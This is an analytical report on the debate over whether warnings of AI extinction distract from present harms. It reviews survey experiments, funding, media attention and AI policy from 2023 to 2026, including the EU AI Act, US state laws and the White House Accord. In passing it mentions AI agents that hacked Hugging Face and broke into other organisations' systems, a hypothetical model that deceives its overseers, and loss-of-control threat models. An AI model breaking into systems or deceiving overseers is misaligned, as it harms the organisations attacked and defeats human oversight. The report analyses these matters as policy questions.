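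Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third.

If the distraction claim is right, the same headlines should lower ratings for present harms. The results below use P values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted because they were testing many hypotheses. By the usual standard, a value below 0.05 means that chance is unlikely to explain the effect.

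| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction claim predicts. The exception is the rating of impact in the second study, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not recur in the third study, which was larger and whose results make a true drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. A simple average of the two studies gives a drop of about 0.15 points, which would be small even if real.

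The title of Hoes's paper makes a slightly stronger claim than she did in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. There she said only that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

The study also doesn't test the most plausible route to distraction, which is that a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software because a newspaper has limited space. Measuring that effect would require comparing readers of the first story with readers of the second, not with people who read nothing. The ratings don't make participants choose between the two dangers either. Someone can give both eight out of ten and still have time to attend a meeting about only one.

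Participants in the experiments read five headlines in one sitting, which is much less exposure than months of coverage. By 2024 the control group had already been exposed to a year of warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of slightly more of them. The participants also do not award grants or draft laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, concludes that the finding counts against a simple version of the claim that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but does not settle how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulation.

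### Money and research effort

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds most of them unsupported. Risto Uuk, one of the seven co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper's evidence about funding comes from Grunewald's late 2023 analysis of grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main funders of AI ethics.

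The Ford Foundation's grants to two groups that study AI's present harms grew after the warnings of extinction. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction risk, Ford gave Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years. Its earlier grant had been $1 million over three years, so the yearly amount rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. Ford also gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years, more than all its earlier grants to the group combined. In November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms.

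Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so the 2023 figures might have come too early to show any damage. The later record does not show any either. The Humanity AI coalition has pledged $500 million, more than twice the amount promised in 2023, although the full sum may not be paid and the coalition's first round of grants was small.

Growth in funding for AI ethics does not rule out distraction, because the field might have received even more if nobody had warned of extinction. But AI ethics and AI safety have mostly not competed for the same donors. Ford and MacArthur fund AI ethics, while Coefficient Giving funds AI safety. If Coefficient Giving had spent nothing on advanced AI, more of that money would probably have gone to its other causes, such as preventing malaria or freeing hens from cages, than to audits of welfare software.

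The Packard Foundation is an exception because it supports both METR and the Humanity AI coalition, so it could in principle move money from one field to the other. Public bodies are a more serious exception because they often have one budget for every kind of AI risk. Phillips reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has shifted its evaluations from ethical concerns to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. That is a loss for research on present harms, though a government worried about foreign hackers might have made the same change even if nobody had warned of extinction.

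The past may also be a poor guide to the next few years. Anthropic's founders and employees have promised large sums to charity, and most have not yet chosen where to send them. Researchers who study extinction risk and those who study present harms will both ask these new donors for money, and many of the donors already fear advanced AI.

There is less evidence about research effort. Markus and colleagues found that the share of AI papers about society held steady, but they counted safety and fairness together, so one could have grown at the other's expense without changing the total. Surveys do not show that researchers are fixated on extinction. Few respondents to the UCL survey named it as their greatest worry, and when Saeri and colleagues asked experts for their top three concerns, no more than 27% chose any single risk. A better test would be to follow graduates who took jobs in AI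 safety and ask what they would otherwise have done. If most would have built products for technology companies, AI safety has drawn little talent away from AI ethics.

### Media attention and expert standing

Grunewald's analysis also used Google search data to see whether interest in existential risk reduced interest in other subjects. Ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations connected with AI ethics showed no clear effect. Interest rose for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and fell for copyright and the phrase "AI ethics". Interest in copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small.

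This is weak evidence. The method assumes that only general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and the other topic, but a single news story could easily raise both. The figures also cover only searches, not what editors print, and they stop in 2023, well before the warnings of September 2026.

The events of that September give some support to each side. Lennard complained that the executives' warnings came just as bans on AI in classrooms and opposition to data centres were spreading. If so, three years of talk about extinction had not kept people from organising against present harms. The warnings even gave journalists a reason to write about those harms. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with the recent discussion of doomsday before turning to weapons that AI already helps to aim. A few days later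 Jacobin published its article on the damage AI is already doing. Jacobin is only one magazine, but its editors evidently did not have to choose between the two subjects, even with limited space.

Critics, however, also lose time responding to talk of extinction. Gebru said on Gil Duran's podcast that she keeps having to explain to reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist" (transcript in Duran, 2026, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*). A count of her interviews would show that she gets plenty of attention, but not how much of each interview was spent on extinction instead of data workers.

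The claim about expert standing has better support. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement's warning almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament. Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He also leads the International AI Safety Report, which dropped its sections on bias, privacy and the environment in 2026. Governments use this report to learn what experts think, and unlike a magazine, it has no close substitute. When it drops its section on a subject, those readers are hard to reach on that subject elsewhere.

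Bengio was one of the most famous scientists in the field before he warned anyone of extinction, so his standing did not come from the warnings, although they changed how he used it. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the extinction statement alongside executives. This rebuts the charge that only executives took part in the debate, but it does not explain why the people who study welfare systems or represent workers were missing, which was Kak's question.

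*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate between utopia and doom nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do in the global South. Its example is Kenya, where misinformation campaigns did damage before chatbots existed. If so, attendees at an AI ethics conference in a rich country can overlook the same people as the signatories of a letter about extinction do.

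### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some critics make the separate claim that warnings of extinction help sell AI. They usually call such warnings "criti-hype", a term coined in 2021 by Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, for criticism that greatly exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that make it. The term also applies to criticism of other technologies, such as the claim that targeted advertisements can control voters' minds, which flatters the firms that sell the advertisements.

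Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna apply the idea to existential risk in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that a machine that could end the world must be very capable, so investors will want a share of it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) adds that the story presents the companies as the only people who can protect humanity from what they are building. Gebru finds the same message in the open letters. She told Duran that the people who write them promise utopia if "the good guys" are in charge and an apocalypse if anyone else is.

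Swoboda and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that warnings cause investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT had just come out, which could explain both the money and the fear. They also note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. An arms manufacturer would be a closer comparison. People don't buy cigarettes because they are dangerous, but AI companies sell capability, and a warning about a very capable machine can also describe the product.

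Many people who warn of severe danger have nothing to sell. Phillips mentions independent academics, regulators and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, although Bailey warned about the banking system, not extinction. Others gave up their jobs. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the industry freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares. Coxon resigned and said that the fears of people who build AI were "not a marketing stunt". Soon afterwards, two more researchers left Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR.

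These departures are good evidence of sincerity, and better evidence than Hubinger's estimate, because he kept his job. But a sincere warning can still raise a company's value. Lennard's argument is about who benefits, and she says explicitly that it does not depend on what anyone believes. Testing it would require knowing how warnings affect share prices and sales.

The little evidence on how the warnings affected AI companies' business is mixed. A caption in Seymour's Jacobin article says that talk of the end of the human race "hasn’t hurt business", but Lennard wrote that AI shares had fallen in the days after the September warnings. Two months later Anthropic listed on the stock market at a lower value than some journalists had assumed in October. Too much else was happening to infer the warnings' effect from these prices.

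Gebru's own account is hard to test for another reason. She told Duran that the companies had stepped up the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public, and also that they were now using it as an excuse not to. Anthropic listed two weeks after the interview appeared, but her account would also have fitted if it had not. Her charge about liability is more useful because researchers can check whether companies escaped any existing legal duty by promising to regulate themselves.

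### What papers on existential risk take for granted

If the warnings rest on poor arguments, they deserve less attention even if they draw none away from present harms. Bareis and colleagues therefore examined the assumptions behind academic papers on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and found 233 records. After removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject, they had 81 left, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

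Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define dangerous AI by comparing it with people, and that a good number assume it will become conscious or sentient without explaining how. The papers often include numerical predictions. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another gives a 5% chance of AGI within a few years. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation seem precise. They also found that almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that limits on hardware and research productivity will slow AI's growth.

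The finding about chips and money is the most damaging. Anyone who predicts that AI will improve itself faster and faster should say where the computing power will come from, since much of the rest of AI research has become a struggle over it. The finding about consciousness matters less because, although some of the papers may well be careless about consciousness, the main argument for danger doesn't depend on it. An AI system that pursues a badly chosen goal could do harm without feeling anything, as the agents that hacked Hugging Face presumably did.

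The sample also limits what readers can conclude about AI safety from the review. Much of that field's work appears in preprints, company reports and forum posts, which Bareis and colleagues deliberately left out. The 81 papers they reviewed include a proposal to build humanoid robots as humanity's heirs, which has little to do with the work of METR or Redwood. The review mostly uses phrases such as "a considerable proportion" to describe how common each assumption is, so readers cannot tell whether a weakness affects 20 papers or 60.

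Bareis and colleagues also endorse the distraction claim. They write that spending resources on one future "inevitably" redirects them from something else. This is true of any single budget, but they offer no data on which budgets lost resources. They also say that the investor Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential risk agenda into American policymaking, which is odd, because Andreessen has argued forcefully against slowing AI down.

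### Present harms that add up

Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk because present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk from AI. A decisive catastrophe happens suddenly, for example when a very capable system seizes control. An accumulative one builds up from many smaller harms, which weaken institutions until society collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

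An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), makes a related argument. It suggests ways that current and near-term AI systems could increase the danger from other known sources. For example, if automated propaganda leaves half a country unwilling to believe its health ministry, the next pandemic could kill many more people. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it would come from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

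On this view, work on present harms and work on extinction risk compete less for money. A project to keep people in charge of military targeting addresses a present harm and also lowers the chance of a catastrophic war. Richards and colleagues, who are sceptical of extinction warnings, similarly say that work on manipulation and surveillance can also reduce long-term risks.

The idea of accumulative existential risk cannot remove all of the conflict between warnings of extinction and attention to present harms. To count as accumulative, a harm has to weaken a society's ability to correct its mistakes, and most present harms do not. A welfare agency that wrongly stops a claimant's payments does her serious damage, but it could do the same to a hundred thousand people without bringing civilisation closer to collapse. If researchers had to present her case as an existential risk to get it funded,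 they would have accepted the ranking that Whittaker objects to. Nobody has yet measured how much AI has weakened societies' ability to correct their mistakes, so estimates of accumulative risk are no firmer than estimates of a sudden takeover.

The possibility of slow collapse does not make research on sudden catastrophe unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues consider the argument that society could prevent disaster by dealing with familiar human failings such as recklessness and poor regulation. They answer that researchers may need to study extreme cases to learn which failings matter most. They use "existential risk" mainly to mean extinction, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The usual, broader definition also includes a slow collapse from which nobody recovers.

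### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms | Probably false for brief exposure, and untested for months of coverage |
| They take money from AI ethics | No sign of this among foundations, but plausible where one public budget covers both |
| They take researchers from AI ethics | Unknown |
| They push present harms out of the news | Weak evidence against |
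| They give one group of experts more say in official advice | Probably true, though fame and concern about security also played a part |
| They work as advertising for AI companies | Possible as an effect, but false as a general account of why people give them |

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is most convincing when applied to institutions that must choose which risks to work on, such as a government institute with a fixed staff or an official report with a fixed number of chapters. It is least convincing when applied to the public, where researchers have tested it best. Critics who want to prove the claim would do better to collect the budgets and work plans of a dozen such institutions from before and after 2023 than to run another survey. Some of those plans are already public.

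## Which AI risks governments took up from 2023 to 2026

On 24 May 2023, six days before the statement on extinction appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The official account listed disinformation, national security and "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. Two weeks later Sunak announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. The expert groups that Haas called epistemic communities gain influence in much the same way, but these advisers also ran the companies that the government might have to regulate.

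### From Bletchley to Delhi

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Participants held four discussions of risk on the first day. Three covered misuse of the most advanced models, sudden leaps in their abilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered elections, bias, crime and global inequality together.

More than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter, which Britain's Trades Union Congress helped to organise, calling the summit a closed event dominated by big technology firms. They said it shut out the workers and communities most exposed to AI, such as people fired or refused a loan by an algorithm. They were half right, because the government's list of participants included no trade union but did include AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, as well as the Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy.

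The Bletchley declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, is less focused on catastrophic risk than its reputation suggests. It mentions fairness, bias and privacy, and does not use the word "extinction". But its strongest language is about the "catastrophic" harm that the most capable models might do, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

France changed the agenda when it hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. President Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The closing statement took up several concerns of AI ethics, including energy use, jobs and market concentration. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government said the statement did too little on national security and on how global governance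 would work in practice.

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. When Sunak's government launched the institute in 2023, it promised that the institute would study everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme risk of losing control of AI completely. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, announced that the renamed institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

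The institute kept its work on loss of control after the change but dropped the work at the other end of its original range. In July 2025 it was backing alignment research because today's methods are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow" (quoted by Loi and colleagues). In June 2025 the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

India hosted the next summit, in February 2026. More than 80 countries signed its declaration, this time including the United States, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). MeriTalk contrasts the declaration's "industry-led voluntary measures" with Bletchley's focus on safety. Common Dreams reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who led the American delegation, said at the summit that "we totally reject global governance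 of AI".

At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the secretary-general called for a global system of rules (Brookings, 2026). In September, all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed light regulation without new agencies. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 issued at the same time, begins with productivity and competitiveness.

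### What the legal texts cover

Summit declarations bind nobody, so laws and executive orders are better evidence of what governments took up.

| Text | Present harms covered | Severe dangers covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs | Threats to national security | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Manipulation, social scoring, unfair hiring and lending | Systemic risk from the most capable models | Law, applying in stages |
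| Colorado's AI law, 2024 | Discrimination by algorithms | None | Passed, then challenged in court |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | None | Catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion | Law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | None | "Critical harm" from the most advanced models | Law |
| US Executive Order 14409, 2026 | None | Cyberattacks | Voluntary for companies |
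| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | None | Superintelligent AI | Proposed |

The two American executive orders show how much federal policy changed in under three years. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) began with a list of dangers that placed discrimination and the displacement of workers before national security. The full text of its 2026 successor does not mention discrimination, the displacement of workers, extinction or loss of control.

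### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the open letters, and based the law on what people use AI for. During negotiations, the European Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models, so the Act regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves.

The first kind covers uses of AI. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next level down is "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan or a public benefit. The software that stopped the welfare claimant's payments would count as high-risk if a European agency used it. Its developer would have to check the training data for bias and keep technical records, and someone at the agency would have to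 be able to overrule it.

The second kind covers models, whatever people use them for. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The legal definition of systemic risk includes damage to fundamental rights.

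The code of practice that helps developers comply with the EU AI Act is narrower than the Act itself. Its first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination in the main list of systemic risks. The final version, from July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must still consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but they have more discretion over which of these to identify.

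The two halves of the Act are also taking effect on different schedules. Most of the bans took effect in February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses were also due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Rules for hiring, credit and benefits now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the delay does not affect the bans already in force or the duties for general-purpose models.

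The stated reasons for this had nothing to do with extinction, although it looks like a victory for severe risks over present harms. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, explains that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. Only one of those standards had been published by October.

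Missing standards cannot be the whole explanation. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models, yet the duties for those models went ahead with the code of practice as a substitute. A similar substitute for high-risk uses would have been harder to write, since it would have to suit thousands of employers, banks and public agencies rather than a few developers. But European politicians also wanted to reduce the demands on business. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, quotes the language of "burden reduction" and competitiveness used around the omnibus. Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates, considers the changes mostly cosmetic.

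The omnibus did add protection against one present harm. It bans AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Laws in the American states

Congress has passed no general law on AI, but states have passed their own AI laws. Colorado's law, enacted in May 2024, requires companies to take reasonable care that AI does not discriminate in decisions about work, housing, credit and similar matters. Illinois passed a law that August against discriminatory AI in employment.

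California and New York passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 but later signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar reporting duties. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, according to *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*.

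The federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating either way. Common Dreams reports that the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025. The White House (2026) has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit to block Colorado's discrimination law.

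### Washington in 2026

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. It tells agencies to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The government could therefore get access well before the public does. Law firms and journalists often describe the timing simply as 30 days before release.

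A model qualifies only on the basis of its ability in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. A model that discriminated against every job applicant over 50 or deceived its overseers would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order also states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence.

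People who wanted more oversight complained about the secrecy. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, published a coalition's letter asking the president to release the framework. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials compromise by keeping the tests classified but publishing the thresholds that trigger a review. That seems workable, because export controls on chips already use public thresholds.

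On 29 September, after the summer's hacking incidents and the warnings that followed, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the Accord also covers ordinary models, because Trump told federal agencies the same day to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "AI". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Amodei signed, but said it was only "a start".

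The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on the dates reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also hires its own auditor, so it can still choose a friendlier one.

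The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". AI safety researchers have worried about this for years. The concern entered federal policy after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

Six days before the Accord, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much tougher measure, a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval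 to deploy them. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

### Present harms in law after the warnings

Governments continued to address discrimination after the spring of 2023, which suggests that talk of extinction did not crowd present harms out of law. Biden issued his order five months after the extinction statement, Colorado and Illinois acted the next year, and the EU kept its rules on discriminatory uses when it added rules on systemic risk. Sanders, who sponsored the bill most concerned with human extinction, had introduced another in June to tax the largest AI companies' shares and put the proceeds in a public fund.

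The federal retreat has a simpler cause, which is that the Trump administration objects to the rules against biased AI themselves. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists a July 2025 order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" among Trump's earlier measures. Officials dismissed warnings of extinction as hand-wringing, so those warnings are unlikely to have distracted them from discrimination.

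Two cases fit the claim better. Britain's institute stopped working on bias but kept working on alignment, and the drafters of the EU's code removed discrimination from the main list of systemic risks but kept loss of control. Both had to choose from a long list of dangers, and the two concerns compete most directly in that kind of choice. The EU's change removed less protection than it might seem, because the other half of the Act deals with discrimination at length. The postponement of that half until December 2027 has probably deprived people of more protection than the change to the code.

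### What companies asked for and what they got

To show regulatory capture, critics have to identify a decision that the industry changed. The best-known accusation is about licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful models, and critics replied that licences would protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Congress never passed such a law, and the 2026 order rules out any reading that would create a licensing requirement.

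Companies have had more success in weakening rules than in obtaining them. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials in 2022 not to class general models such as GPT-3 as high-risk. OpenAI said that its models had many uses and that it already took precautions. The final AI Act does not automatically class such models as high-risk. Later in 2023, the French company Mistral and several governments fought the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and neither campaign relied on fear of extinction.

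Loi and colleagues argue that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with that argument, because it dealt with catastrophic risks, which they consider harmless to business, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI said the federal government should handle such risks because they affected national security, and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it ignored the dangers of smaller models.

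The technology industry has since put money into elections. In 2025, backers of the political committee Leading the Future, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged over $100 million. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Companies have also fought discrimination laws, as xAI did when it sued Colorado, so their opposition depends more on whether a law would bind them than on which harm it covers.

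The executive order of June 2026 is the clearest decision to examine. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump withdrew an earlier version amid concern that it could hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's preview of new models from 90 days to 30. A managing director of the lobbying firm BGR, previously a lawyer for Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry and its advocates", but said that much of what industry disliked had stayed in (BGR, 2026). The cut is consistent with capture, but an official who feared falling behind China might have made it without any lobbying.

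The Accord supports the critics more strongly. The Associated Press reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk had asked for more government oversight and that Trump resisted. Under the resulting pact, the companies police themselves, much as Gebru had said they wanted to. However, the Accord cannot release anyone from liability under existing law, and Basu notes that it allows for future "laws or regulations", so companies that want binding rules can still ask Congress for them.

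People who warn of extinction do not always favour the companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) advised the government to require off-switches, enforce antitrust law strictly and track lost jobs. As an example of the access such groups have, Loi and colleagues cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. But the main recommendation from that work, in 2024, was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development. There is little sign that the fellowship changed what the senators decided.

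### Security and competition

Wang pointed out in 2024 that rivalry with China gave people with different ideas of AI safety a reason to cooperate, and warned that it could shut down debate about what safety should include. The next two years bear this out, as national security explains which dangers Britain and the United States kept on their agendas. Weapons and hacking suit defence and intelligence officials because they involve an obvious enemy, unlike an unfair benefits decision. The White House's AI task force reflects the same priorities. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The commission protects consumers, but no civil rights or labour agency shares the leadership.

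Economic competition explains much of the rest, including the shorter preview of new models in Washington and, in part, the delay to Europe's high-risk rules. It worked against both AI ethics and AI safety, since a company racing a Chinese rival has little time for bias audits or long safety tests. Warnings of extinction may still have helped involve security officials by convincing governments that a few very capable models deserved special attention. The texts cannot show how much of that attention would have come anyway once models became good at hacking.

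Europe banned tools that undress people in photographs, a decision that neither security nor competition explains. Early in 2026, users of xAI's Grok had flooded X with sexualised images of real women, and few politicians wanted to defend the product. Harris had asked about a woman threatened with such images when she visited Britain for the 2023 summit. The law that banned the tools also delayed protection from unfair decisions about jobs, loans and benefits.
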